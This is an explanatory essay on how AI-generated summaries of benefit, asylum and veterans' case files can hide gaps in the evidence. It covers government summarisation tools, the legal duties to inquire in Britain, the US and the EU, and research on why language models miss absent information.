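# How AI summaries should handle gaps in case files used for official decisions

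## Case files, summaries and the kinds of gap

A case file is the full set of documents an agency or insurer uses to decide one claim or application. For a disability benefit, it usually holds the claim form, letters from doctors and employers, medical notes and the record of any interview. For an asylum claim, the main document is the transcript of a long interview, and the file also holds identity papers, medical reports and anything else the applicant could bring. The caseworker is the official, adjudicator or claims handler who decides the claim or prepares the decision. Later readers of the file include a colleague who checks the quality of decisions, the claimant's lawyer and an appeal tribunal.

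These files are long. A US veteran's electronic claims folder holds about 100 documents and 1,300 pages on average, according to a contractor's case study reported by MeriTalk, a government technology trade publication. In *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), a research note from the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, officials put some asylum interview transcripts at 50 pages or more. Paul Shute, a former senior benefits official at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), told The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, that most of a claim's waiting time was spent gathering and making sense of the evidence.

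A summary is meant to cut that time. A caseworker can use one to get oriented before reading the file, or to recall a case after some weeks away. They can also read the summary instead of the file, in which case they will make the decision without any information the summary leaves out.

### How a language model shortens a file

A large language model is a statistical program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To summarise a file, software first turns scans and recordings into plain text and joins that text to an instruction, called the prompt, such as "Summarise the basis of the claim in one page." The model then computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the prompt, the file and the summary so far. The software picks one piece, adds it, and repeats until the summary is complete. If the file is too long for the model to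 process at once, the software can split it into portions, have the model summarise each one, and then have it summarise the summaries. A conflict between page 12 and page 900 can disappear in this process because no single portion contains both pages.

A summary written by generative AI is new text, so a sentence in it may not correspond to any passage of the file. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing for the UK government and parliament, bases much of its criticism on the point that such a tool can filter or leave out facts that bear on the decision. Software that only copies out passages can also leave things out, but it cannot make up a sentence.

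### Five gaps in one invented file

A gap is material information that the file lacks, leaves unclear or states in conflicting ways. Information is material if it could affect the outcome under the legal test that applies. The claimant's shoe size, for example, is not a gap in a disability-benefit file, because it would not affect whether the claimant qualifies.

This section and later ones use an invented claim for a disability benefit as an example. The file contains a claim form, a letter from the employer, a letter from a hospital consultant, the family doctor's notes and an interview transcript. The benefit runs from the day the claimant stopped work and pays a higher rate to people who need care at night.

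The consultant's letter cites a scan report that is not in the file. A missing document like this is the easiest gap to notice because another document mentions it. The caseworker also knows whom to ask for it. Until the report arrives, the caseworker can't tell whether the scan helps or damages the claim.

The doctor's notes stop for five months and then resume. The gap isn't marked, so a reader finds it only by comparing the dates of consecutive entries. The claimant may have felt better, seen another doctor while staying with a relative, or been unable to get an appointment, or the surgery may have sent an incomplete printout. Some of these explanations would weaken the claim and others would not affect it, but a reader can't tell from the file which one is true.

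The claimant says on the claim form that work stopped in March, but the employer says May. Each document is clear by itself, and the gap appears only when someone compares them. Two months of benefit depend on the date. The dates could both be right if the claimant went on sick leave in March and came off the payroll in May, but no document mentions sick leave.

In the interview transcript, the typist wrote "inaudible" in place of the claimant's answer to a question about how far they can walk. The claimant said something, but the record does not preserve it. Illegible handwriting and translated sentences with two possible readings have the same effect.

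Nobody asked about care needs at night, although the higher rate depends on them. This kind of gap is the hardest to see because the transcript looks complete, with a reply to every question the interviewer asked. The claimant may not know that needs at night count. Who should bear the consequences is a legal matter that varies from scheme to scheme.

A search of the file could find three of these gaps through the reference to the scan, the typist's mark and the two dates. The missing months and the unasked question leave no text to search for. To find them, a caseworker or a program needs to know, from a source outside the file, the period the evidence should cover and the points the legal test depends on.

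### Gaps, omissions and invented statements

A gap is something missing from the file itself, whether or not anyone summarizes it. Omissions and invented statements are faults in the summary. An omission is something in the file that the summary leaves out. An invented statement, which researchers often call a hallucination, is one that nothing in the file supports.

Gaps in the file, omissions from the summary and invented statements need different fixes. A caseworker fills a gap by getting more evidence, for instance by writing to the hospital or phoning the claimant. If the summary omits something, the caseworker can find it in the file. An invented statement has to be removed from the summary. It does the most harm when it hides a gap, because a caseworker who believes the file answers a question has no reason to look for the answer elsewhere.

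Here is how some plausible sentences from a summary of the invented file would fare:

| Sentence in the summary | What the file holds | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "The claimant stopped work in March." | March on the claim form, May in the employer's letter | Omission of the employer's date, which hides a gap |
| "A scan confirmed the injury." | A reference to a scan report, without the report | Invented finding on top of a gap |
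| "The claimant can walk only short distances." | A question about walking and an inaudible answer | Invented answer on top of a gap |
| "The claimant needs no care at night." | No question and no answer about nights | Invented statement on top of a gap |

The sentence about March is hard to classify. It has support in the file, because the claim form gives March. But the summary includes only one side of a conflict in the file, so the caseworker sees a settled fact where there is a gap.

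A summary can also mislead when it leaves out nothing in the file and invents nothing. For example, it might report every entry in the doctor's notes correctly but not mention the five months without entries. A checker who compared it with the file line by line would pass it, and the caseworker would believe the medical history was continuous.

Official descriptions of errors tend not to make these distinctions. The War Horse quotes a 2023 finding by VA's inspector general that a US claims tool "identified false evidence, and missed relevant information". The first error is close to an invented statement and the second is an omission. The finding does not cover gaps in the files themselves. The Home Office counted "inaccurate" summaries and those with "missing information" together, as 9% of the summaries in its pilots, so the figure does not show how often the tool left something out and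 how often it got something wrong.

### The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool

Those pilots tested Asylum Case Summarisation, a tool that condenses the transcript of an asylum interview into a short document for the official who decides the claim. The tool receives only the transcript, not the whole case file, so it could detect an inaudible answer or two conflicting answers, but not a conflict between the interview and a medical report.

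The Home Office ran two eight-week pilot phases in the same two decision-making units. From May to June 2024, 60 decision-makers had the tool and 15 worked without it. From September to October, 45 had it and 15 did not. Staff with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies a review time of about 72 minutes without it. Participants logged their own cases, 334 with the tool and 95 without, and the Home Office warns that self-reporting may have introduced errors. Of the 26 people who answered the survey after the first phase, 77% felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% felt that it gave them the right amount of information. The designers deliberately left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple.

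The tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question (Norris, 2026). Norris also states that decision-makers must read all the evidence before they decide. Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers do not have to verify the output against the original material. Both can be true, because an official can read every page of a transcript without comparing it with the summary. Still, a duty to read everything is in some tension with a tool whose measured benefit is less time spent on transcripts. Some of that time may be saved on second readings, since users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher.

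No published government document names the model that the tool runs on, according to Illingworth (2026) in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, but other reports describe it. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, an article about documents that the campaign group Foxglove obtained under freedom-of-information law, calls it a "GPT-4-based model". *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by Open Rights Group, the digital-rights group for which Alsherif works, is more specific. Based on a six-month investigation, it names GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that the Home Office reaches through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The group also says that the tool has gone to all asylum caseworkers. Illingworth adds that claimants may correct the record of their interview but may not see the summary of it. The claimant is often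 the person best able to notice that nobody asked about something important.

### Veterans' benefits in the United States, Australia and Canada

The departments that compensate former soldiers have much the same problem with long medical files, and three have built tools for it.

The US system is the oldest. VA first tried Automated Decision Support in 2021 at a single station, GovCIO Media & Research reported, before language models were in common office use. The tool searches a veteran's folder and federal records for key evidence and compiles a summary sheet for the claims processor. Shute told The War Horse that it now covers more than 170 of VA's diagnostic codes. VA's inventory, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026), describes machine learning that retrieves information, a narrower job than writing free prose. At the start of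 2026, VA was still developing or acquiring a separate tool to summarise the evidence on a claimed condition.

The US system deals with gaps in two rather crude ways. First, a claim qualifies for automated support only if the veteran's service treatment records are in the folder, according to a presentation from SOCOM, the US Special Operations Command; otherwise a claims processor takes it on. The system therefore checks for one missing document before it produces a summary. Second, *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (VA OIG, 2023) reports that the summary sheet carries a note that the system does not check all sources of potentially relevant medical information, so staff still have to search for themselves. The note is accurate, but it doesn't tell the claims processor which source is missing from a particular folder. VA changed the system after the inspector general's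 findings, and the inspector general accepted the changes in December 2025. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) nonetheless reports employees' complaints of mistakes in an automated claims-review tool.

Australia is still at the trial stage. Its Department of Veterans' Affairs first built a proof of concept called MyClaims, which extracted medical details from claim documents, according to iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs tests using AI to tackle 82,645 unprocessed claims*. A prototype called the Claims Document Reader followed. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*, which compares versions of the department's public statement on AI, shows that a trial with volunteers had begun by April 2026 and had become a "prototype pilot" by August. According to the department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, the officials who decide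 claims still assess the evidence directly, and the tool gives no guidance on what to decide.

Canada has gone furthest in using a summary in place of the file. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Claim Summary Tool* covers first applications for two benefits, Disability Pension and Pain and Suffering Compensation. It produces a structured summary with links to the original documents (*Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, Veterans Affairs Canada, 2026). Applicants learn from their decision letter that AI helped to process the claim. The summary becomes part of their official file, and they can request a copy. The department tested the tool by comparing decisions made with and without it.

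A Canadian official can approve a claim without a full manual review of the documents if the summary supports a favourable decision, but must otherwise read the entire file before deciding. This rule protects claimants against omissions, because the official cannot refuse a claim without first reading any evidence the summary left out. However, an invented statement in the claimant's favour could lead to an approval unless the official follows the links.

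## What the law makes of an incomplete file

A caseworker who finds five months missing from a doctor's notes still has to decide what to make of the gap. Its legal meaning depends on who has to prove the point in question (the burden of proof), how likely the point must be before the caseworker accepts it (the standard of proof), and whether the agency must look for more evidence before it decides. These rules differ between countries and between schemes within one country.

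### Britain: reasonable inquiries and weak evidence

The general British duty to look further comes from a dispute about schools. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside dropped its predecessor's plan to end selection by ability, and the education secretary ordered it to carry the plan out. The House of Lords, then the highest court, sided with the council. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson published in March 2026, treats such inquiries as a condition of acting reasonably.

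In Balajigari (2019) the Court of Appeal held that the Tameside duty leaves the official to decide how far to inquire, and that a court should step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. A caseworker may therefore lawfully decide that the missing months don't justify a phone call to the surgery, but they have to know about the gap to make that choice. If a summary presents the medical history as continuous, the caseworker has made no judgement about the missing months, and the agency would find the lack of inquiry harder to defend.

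The House of Lords went further for benefits in Kerr v Department for Social Development (2004), a Northern Irish case about a funeral grant. Baroness Hale described the handling of a claim as a cooperative investigation. The department knows which questions matter, so it has to ask them, and the claimant has to answer as well as they can. If the department can find out a fact and the claimant can't, the department has to do so. In the invented disability claim, nobody asked about care at night, so a British department could hardly hold the missing answer against the claimant.

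In asylum cases the official has to weigh weak evidence as well as strong. The Court of Appeal's *Karanakaran v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2000) concerned whether a Tamil from Sri Lanka could live safely in another part of the country. Lord Justice Sedley held that officials must take everything material into account and that "No probabilistic cut-off operates here". The same court's *SR (Sri Lanka) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* repeats the four grades of evidence from that case: what officials are certain of, what they think is probably true, what they give some credence without calling it probable, and what they give no credence at all, which is the only grade they exclude.

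This affects what counts as an omission. Suppose a claimant reports that a cousin heard the police had come to the house. A summary might leave this out because it is second-hand and perhaps more likely false than true, but the caseworker would still have to weigh it.

The standard of proof has changed since Karanakaran, because the Nationality and Borders Act 2022 split the decision into two stages. The official first decides, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), whether the claimant has the characteristic they say puts them at risk, such as a religion, and whether they fear persecution because of it. The official then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood of persecution on return, which is a lower standard. A gap in the evidence of someone's religion can therefore damage their claim more than a similar gap in the evidence of danger. Claims lodged before 28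 June 2022 stay under the earlier rules, according to the Home Office's guidance, *Assessing credibility and refugee status in asylum claims*.

### Statements without documents

Paragraph 339L of the UK's Immigration Rules deals with statements that no document supports. It puts the duty to substantiate the claim on the claimant, but a statement needs no confirmation if the claimant meets five conditions:

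- They have made a genuine effort to substantiate the claim.
- They have submitted all the relevant material they have, with a satisfactory explanation for anything missing.
- Their account is coherent and plausible and doesn't conflict with the available information.
- They claimed at the earliest possible time, or had a good reason for not doing so.
- They are generally credible.

A claimant who fails one condition doesn't automatically need documents. The official must still consider whether to give them the benefit of the doubt, because even after a genuine effort, a refugee can hardly "prove" every part of the case. The Upper Tribunal quotes this reason in *KS v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* from the handbook of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. Pickup and Nollet add practical reasons in a guide for practitioners. For instance, banned political groups seldom issue membership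 cards, and a relative who posts a document from the home country may be taking a serious risk.

In *MAH Egypt v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023), the tribunal had accepted reliable documents about the arrest, imprisonment and death of the claimant's father but still dismissed the appeal. The Court of Appeal held that the lack of further corroboration was no reason to reject the claim, as the law firm OTS Solicitors' *Corroborating Evidence in Asylum Applications* explains. However, an official may draw an inference if the claimant has failed to produce evidence that was easy to obtain. The claimant's explanation for a missing document is therefore material too, so a summary that notes the absence of a hospital letter should also give the claimant's reason for not having one.

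### The United States: a duty to develop the record

Under US Social Security law, the claimant bears the burden of proof and the agency has a duty to investigate. A person is not considered disabled under the statute unless they provide the medical and other evidence the agency requires (quoted in Pasquale and Malgieri, 2024, *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*).

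Sims v. Apfel (2000) is the usual authority for the agency's side. The Supreme Court held that a claimant could raise arguments in court that she had not put to the agency's internal appeals body. Justice Thomas explained that these proceedings are inquisitorial, meaning that the judge who hears the claim within the agency must investigate the facts and develop the arguments for and against granting benefits. Only four of the nine justices joined that passage, but it restated an older principle. The agency's regulations turn the duty into specific steps. Before the agency finds that someone is not disabled, it must make every reasonable effort to obtain their medical history for at least the 12 months before the application. That means one request to each medical source and, if nothing arrives, one follow-up. If the evidence is still insufficient, the agency can pay for an examination, and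 it then decides on the evidence it has.

Veterans get more help, because section 5103A of title 38 of the US Code requires VA to make reasonable efforts to obtain the evidence they need. For a private doctor's records, this normally means at least two requests. For records held by a federal agency, VA must keep trying until it is reasonably certain that the records do not exist or that further efforts would be futile. If VA fails to get a record, it must tell the veteran which one is missing, how it searched and what it will do next. If the evidence for and against a material point is approximately balanced, section 5107 gives the veteran the benefit of the doubt.

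In AZ v. Shinseki (2013), two veterans sought compensation from VA for post-traumatic stress disorder, which they attributed to sexual assaults during their service. Their service records contained no report of the assaults, and VA counted this against them. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in veterans' cases, held that VA could not use either the missing record or the failure to report as evidence that no assault took place. The absence of a record is evidence that an event didn't happen only if somebody would ordinarily have recorded it, and most victims of sexual assault in the armed forces did not report it.

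AZ does not rule out treating some gaps as evidence. In Maxson v. Gober (2000), the same court let VA consider a long period without medical complaints when it decided whether service had aggravated a veteran's condition. The meaning of a gap depends on whether a record would be expected. If a patient needs treatment every week, five blank months suggest lost pages or a change of clinic. If the doctor told the patient to come back only if the pain got worse, the blank months could be some evidence that it didn't get worse, though they could equally mean that the patient put up with it.

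### The same five months under two rules

Suppose the claimant in the example applies for Social Security disability benefits and says that walking was as hard during the five-month gap as before. If those months fall in the year before the application, the caseworker must ask the doctor's office for the missing entries before refusing the claim, and follow up once if none arrive. If the claimant names another clinic, the caseworker writes there too.

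If the surgery replies that there were no visits, the caseworker knows the printout was complete, but still doesn't know why the claimant stayed away. Social Security's policy on symptoms requires the agency to consider possible reasons, such as cost, before it treats a lack of treatment as inconsistent with the claimed symptoms. The caseworker then decides on the evidence there is. Since the claimant has the burden of proof, they may not get the benefit if nobody can resolve a doubt.

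Similar notes, from a doctor in the claimant's home country, could appear in a British asylum file. The claimant says that the police beat them. The notes stop for five months, when the claimant says they were in hiding. Writing to the surgery could be dangerous because it might alert the authorities there to the asylum claim. The sensible next step is to ask the claimant why there are no entries and whether anyone could safely send other evidence. Someone in hiding has an obvious reason for not seeing a doctor. If the caseworker accepts that reason and the other conditions of paragraph 339L hold, the claimant's statement about the five months does not need supporting documents.

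The caseworker starts inquiries with the surgery in the Social Security claim and with the claimant in the asylum claim. Writing in a summary that the injuries "had apparently healed" during those months would discourage both inquiries.

### Is the summary part of the decision?

All these duties fall on the official or agency that makes the decision. Whether a bad summary can put them in breach depends on how much the decision relies on it. In their opinion for Open Rights Group, Allen, Masters and Jackson start from the fact that the Home Office's interview tool writes new text rather than just indexing existing text. Johari (2026) goes further, saying that the tool reconstructs the applicant's account and that nothing in the summary shows where the reconstruction departs from the transcript.

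The barristers' main argument, about relevant considerations, is that the official must personally consider all the material evidence, so it isn't enough for software to have processed it. They accept that no problem arises if the official uses the summary as an aid and also properly considers all the source material. If the official relies on the summary instead, and it has left out something relevant, there is a significant risk that the decision is unlawful.

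They also argue that a decision based on an inaccurate summary may contain a material error of fact. The leading case, E v Secretary of State for the Home Department (2004), sets fairly strict conditions. The mistake must concern an existing fact, which can include whether evidence on a point was available. The true position must be uncontentious and objectively verifiable, the claimant must not be to blame, and the mistake must have played a material part in the reasoning. A claimant could probably meet these conditions if the official relied on an invented answer in a summary, because anyone can check the transcript. The conditions would be harder to meet with the missing scan, since nobody knows what it showed.

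Different faults in a summary therefore lead to different legal complaints. An invented statement points to an error of fact, and an omission points to a failure to consider relevant evidence. If the summary hides a gap in the file, the natural complaint is that the official breached the Tameside duty to make reasonable inquiries. The barristers, however, mainly use that duty to argue that the Home Office had to investigate the tool itself before adopting it, by measuring its errors, its effect on the quality of decisions and its possible bias, and by considering alternatives. They rely partly on the pilot's 9% figure, which they read as a rate of inaccuracy alone.

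British law generally requires the person who holds a power to exercise it with independent judgement. From what they know of the tool's use, the barristers do not think officials have delegated their decisions to it, but they add that this conclusion could change depending on how officials use it in practice. On this point, their opinion is more favourable to the Home Office than its critics sometimes suggest.

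The barristers' last argument is that fairness gives claimants a right to know that the Home Office uses AI and to see the summary, because the stakes are so high and claimants are well placed to correct a summary of their own words. They reach a similar result through data protection law, which gives people rights to see their personal data and to have errors corrected. That law has an exemption for immigration control, but they cannot see how it would apply here.

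### The Home Office's answer

The Home Office says the tool is only an aid. In November 2025 Norris told Parliament that its asylum tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". After the opinion came out, a spokesperson said that AI would not decide asylum claims and would support decisions by trained officials, according to *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*, Newswav's repost of a report in The Independent. Norris also points to the department's quality checks, which include a question on whether the official considered all the documents submitted.

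The department gave the same reason for not telling claimants about the tool. In a reply to a freedom-of-information request, which the barristers quote, it called the summary an additional aid that does not remove the need to review the full transcript. This argument has some merit, because the claimant can already get the transcript, and if the official decides from the transcript, the claimant has had access to the material the decision was based on.

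It answers the complaint about delegation. It also answers the complaint about relevant considerations if caseworkers do read everything, but whether they do is a question of fact. I don't think it fully answers the complaint about fairness.

An official who has read a wrong statement in the summary may still let it influence the decision after reading the transcript, and the claimant would have no chance to object. In June 2026 Norris described the department's AI as providing information "that can further inform choices". If that information informs a choice, it is part of the reasoning, even if an official makes the choice.

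The dispute is still open. In October 2026 Open Rights Group reported that the Home Office was still not telling claimants about the summaries. The borders and immigration inspector had by then asked the group for more information while planning next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). A Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that caseworkers use the tools only for help in "navigating interview records and policy information". That description understates the role of a tool that writes its own account of the interview.

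### European Union rules on preparatory steps

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a preparatory step can itself count as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan. After a lender turned her down, a woman wanted to know how SCHUFA had reached her score. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency would not have to.

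A claimant who can't see the summary of their interview is in a rather similar position. But the SCHUFA rule applies less clearly to a summary than to a score, because a low score almost settles a loan application, whereas a caseworker with a summary still has to judge credibility and apply a legal test. The analogy is closest when the caseworker reads only the summary. The ruling doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

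The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with preparatory work directly. It places extra duties on uses it lists as high-risk, including helping authorities examine asylum and visa applications, and evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits. For insurance, the list covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, so a tool that summarises claims would normally fall outside it.

Even a listed use is not classed as high-risk if the tool performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome. The Act's preamble gives file handling as an example of such a task, including indexing, searching and text processing. A developer could plausibly argue that a summary tool counts as file handling. An opponent could reply that a summary influences the outcome whenever the caseworker relies on it. They could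 add that the exemption never covers profiling, which means automated processing to evaluate aspects of a person such as health or behaviour.

The classification matters to claimants because an authority that uses a high-risk tool to help make decisions about people must tell them it is doing so and must assign competent staff to oversee the tool. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make certain older systems comply.

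### Exclusion or governed use

Pasquale and Malgieri see a strong case for keeping generated text out of administrative decisions altogether. They consider an agency that scores benefit claims by how closely their wording resembles that of past successful claims, using scores that nobody can explain in ordinary terms. A chatbot trained on old decisions then writes reasons that look like an official's. They object that such reasons only imitate an explanation. Due process requires the agency to identify the actual grounds for its action, and they argue that a program that predicts the next word cannot do so reliably. They would still let an agency use scores to speed up payment in the most urgent cases, without written reasons, because they think giving no explanation is better than giving a fake one.

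Part of their argument applies poorly to file summaries, because a caseworker can check a summary against the file, whereas there may be nothing against which to check an invented rationale for a score. But their objection does apply if a caseworker copies the summary's wording into a refusal letter, because the letter would then give reasons that no official had worked out from the evidence.

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that agencies should be allowed to use AI, provided that they test it rigorously. It starts with how badly the present system works. In 2023, US states handled nearly half of their denials of food assistance improperly or without adequate notice. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants for unemployment insurance waited over a month for benefits. Automation has also gone badly wrong in Michigan, where a fraud-detection system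 accused nearly 40,000 applicants, with an error rate of 93%.

Ho and colleagues build their legal argument on Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that the procedure a person is due depends partly on the risk of a wrongful loss and on how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk. An agency that hasn't measured its AI tool's errors doesn't know that risk. They conclude that adopting AI without evaluating it is likely to violate due process, and that agencies should compare the tool's risk of error with that of human staff.

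The disagreement is partly about what a claimant is entitled to. For Ho and colleagues, a tool that reduces wrongful refusals serves due process. Pasquale and Malgieri would answer that a claimant is also owed the real reasons for the decision in their own case, which a good average error rate doesn't supply. The case for governed use of file summaries seems stronger the more the official still reads the evidence and writes the reasons. It also depends on what the agency tests. If the agency compares final outcomes, it could miss the claimant whose five blank months nobody asked about, especially if officials working without the tool overlook such gaps just as often.

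## Why language models pass over gaps

Caseworkers also overlook gaps, but some causes are specific to language models. Evidence supports four of these, though it is much stronger for some than for others.

### Missing text gives the model nothing to read

Nearly every current language model relies on attention, a calculation that sets how much each earlier piece of text counts when the model computes the next one. Each piece has a numerical label, called a key, which the calculation compares with what is relevant at that moment. In the invented file, the typist's "inaudible" has a key, but the five months without medical notes have none because there is no text there. The last entry before the gap and the first one after it are next to each other in the text.

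In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find missing text. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from a document, gave a model both the original and the shortened version, and asked it to list the missing lines. The 4,302 items were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code, and averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A simple program could solve all of them by comparing the two versions line by line.

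The answers were scored with F1, which combines two rates. Precision (P) is the share of listed lines that were missing, and recall (R) is the share of missing lines that the model listed. F1 is 2PR/(P + R). If ten lines are missing and the model lists twelve, eight of them correctly, precision is 67%, recall is 80% and F1 is 73%. A model can't score well by listing every line, because its precision would be low.

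The best of the 14 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71.2%, scoring 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on code. GPT-4o, which Open Rights Group names as the model behind the Home Office's interview tool, averaged 42.0%. When Fu and colleagues inserted stray lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. These models could compare two long texts well enough when the difference was added text.

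Models did worse at finding missing lines when fewer were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that after a long deletion a model can keep copying from the original, whereas scattered single deletions keep interrupting it. This is discouraging for case files, which usually contain most of the expected pages.

The most useful result for agencies is that models scored higher when the words "missing line" marked each place a line had been removed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. Marking the gaps with ten underscores instead raised the averages by only 11 to 14 points. Fu and colleagues take the gains as support for the idea that attention has trouble with absences. The gains fit that idea, but a marker would help almost any reader by showing where to look, so the experiment doesn't settle the cause.

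All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and at least one later model does far better on part of the test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about a format for describing evaluations, includes a rerun with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. The pooled score was 71.3% at first and rose to 96.1% after the researchers split the run into batches, checked that no items had dropped out and repeated the failures. On code, the model scored just 44.7%. It found nearly every missing line but listed an average of 13 lines per item when fewer than four were missing. A summary with the same fault would report the real gap along with several false ones.

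The leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still showed only the original 14 models in June 2026, but the strongest models of late 2026 probably find simple deletions easy. Fu and colleagues warn that solving their test would not show that a model can handle missing evidence, because the test supplies the complete original, and a caseworker has no complete version of the doctor's notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that models checking clinical notes are close to chance at noticing omitted facts, even when they have the full transcript.

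### Models answer from insufficient material

Suppose the agency's summary template has a heading for care at night, but the interview transcript contains no question or answer on the subject. The model has to put something under the heading, and "The claimant needs no care at night" is a fluent way to fill the space.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this behaviour by sorting questions according to whether the supplied documents contained enough to answer them. When the documents did not, every model they tested gave wrong answers in many cases where it should have abstained. The models also got a large portion of these questions right, presumably by drawing on their training or guessing well. That ability is useful in a general-knowledge quiz but hazardous with a case file, because the training data cannot show whether a particular claimant needs help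 at night. Training may add to the problem if it rewards a lucky guess more than an admission of ignorance.

A summary might state that the claimant saw no doctor during the missing months, but that follows from the notes only if they are complete. The Federal Circuit reasoned similarly in AZ v. Shinseki about when a missing record counts as evidence.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested this inference with 2,500 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair have the same question and the same listed facts, which don't include the thing the question is about. In one example the record covers everything the question covers, so the right answer is "no", while in the other the record is partial or covers a narrower subject, so the right answer is "unknown". For instance, a conference's official index can show that no paper there had a certain phrase in its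 title, but the top 20 results of a keyword search can't.

Three fairly small models often treated the inadequate records like the complete ones. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" for 37% of the inadequate records, Claude Haiku 4.5 for 41% and Gemma-4-12B for 76%. Stating the rule in the prompt lowered these rates to 27%, 13% and 45%. Adding an instruction to answer "unknown" by default cut Qwen's rate to 13%, but Qwen then answered "unknown" for 31% of the complete records, up from 13%. An agency that just tells its tool to be cautious may therefore get warnings about gaps that don't exist.

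Instructions to use only the supplied text can work very well when that text is plainly unrelated to the question. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the passages it was given. When given three true passages on unrelated subjects, the model abstained in all 147 runs, although it could answer about 84% of the questions without any passages. Material in a case file is rarely so plainly unrelated. The consultant's letter concerns the right claimant and the right injury, and it mentions the scan, so an invented finding would seem plausible.

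*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) comes closer to that situation. Its hardest setting puts a passage with a plausible wrong answer among four related passages that contain no answer. As the title indicates, telling small models to abstain did not solve the problem. Detecting the gap may not be enough either. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) scores detection and abstention separately, because a model can mention a missing condition and still give an answer.

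### The middle of a long file

A model may also fail to report a conflict because it makes poor use of one of the conflicting documents. If the claim form comes first in the file and the employer's letter is on page 400, a summary can easily include the form's March date but omit the letter's May date.

In 2023 Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of a long input, and worst when it was in the middle, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle". Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in summaries in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*. They used an automatic checker to measure how well the source documents supported each sentence of a summary. On most of their six datasets, summary sentences about the middle documents were less well supported than those about the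 first or last ones.

They then had GPT-4o summarise the same documents in different orders. With groups of related scientific papers, support was about 68% when the most important document came first or last and 62% when it was in the middle. With sets of 100 documents, totalling about 88,000 words, support was 63% when the most important documents came first and 85% when they came last. These experiments measured support rather than completeness, but Wan and colleagues cite earlier work in which summaries drew mainly on the first and last sections.

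Of the obvious remedies, only telling the model to focus on a particular part of the input helped, and only moderately. Summarising each document and merging the results made the summaries less well supported by the source documents, as did updating one running summary document by document. Software that splits an overlong case file uses much the same methods.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, 2026) put a school maths problem either at the end or in the middle of other text. When that text was 64,000 tokens of other problems with worked solutions, Xiaomi's older MiMo-v2-Flash model scored 96% with the problem at the end and 8% with it in the middle. Its successor lost 32 points, while three other newer models stayed within six points of their scores at the end. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all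 four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points.

Some of that loss may come from models solving the wrong problem. Among the five older models in the study, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a neighbouring problem. A medical file with dozens of similar appointments gives a model many chances to make the same kind of mistake, although solving a maths problem is very different from writing a summary.

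Two papers from October 2026 differ on how strongly the position of evidence affects language models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* reports a marked effect in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and in languages other than English, but finds that models that reason at length before answering are "almost immune". In *General Decision Models*, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 still made least use of evidence in the middle of the input, even when the input was only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long.

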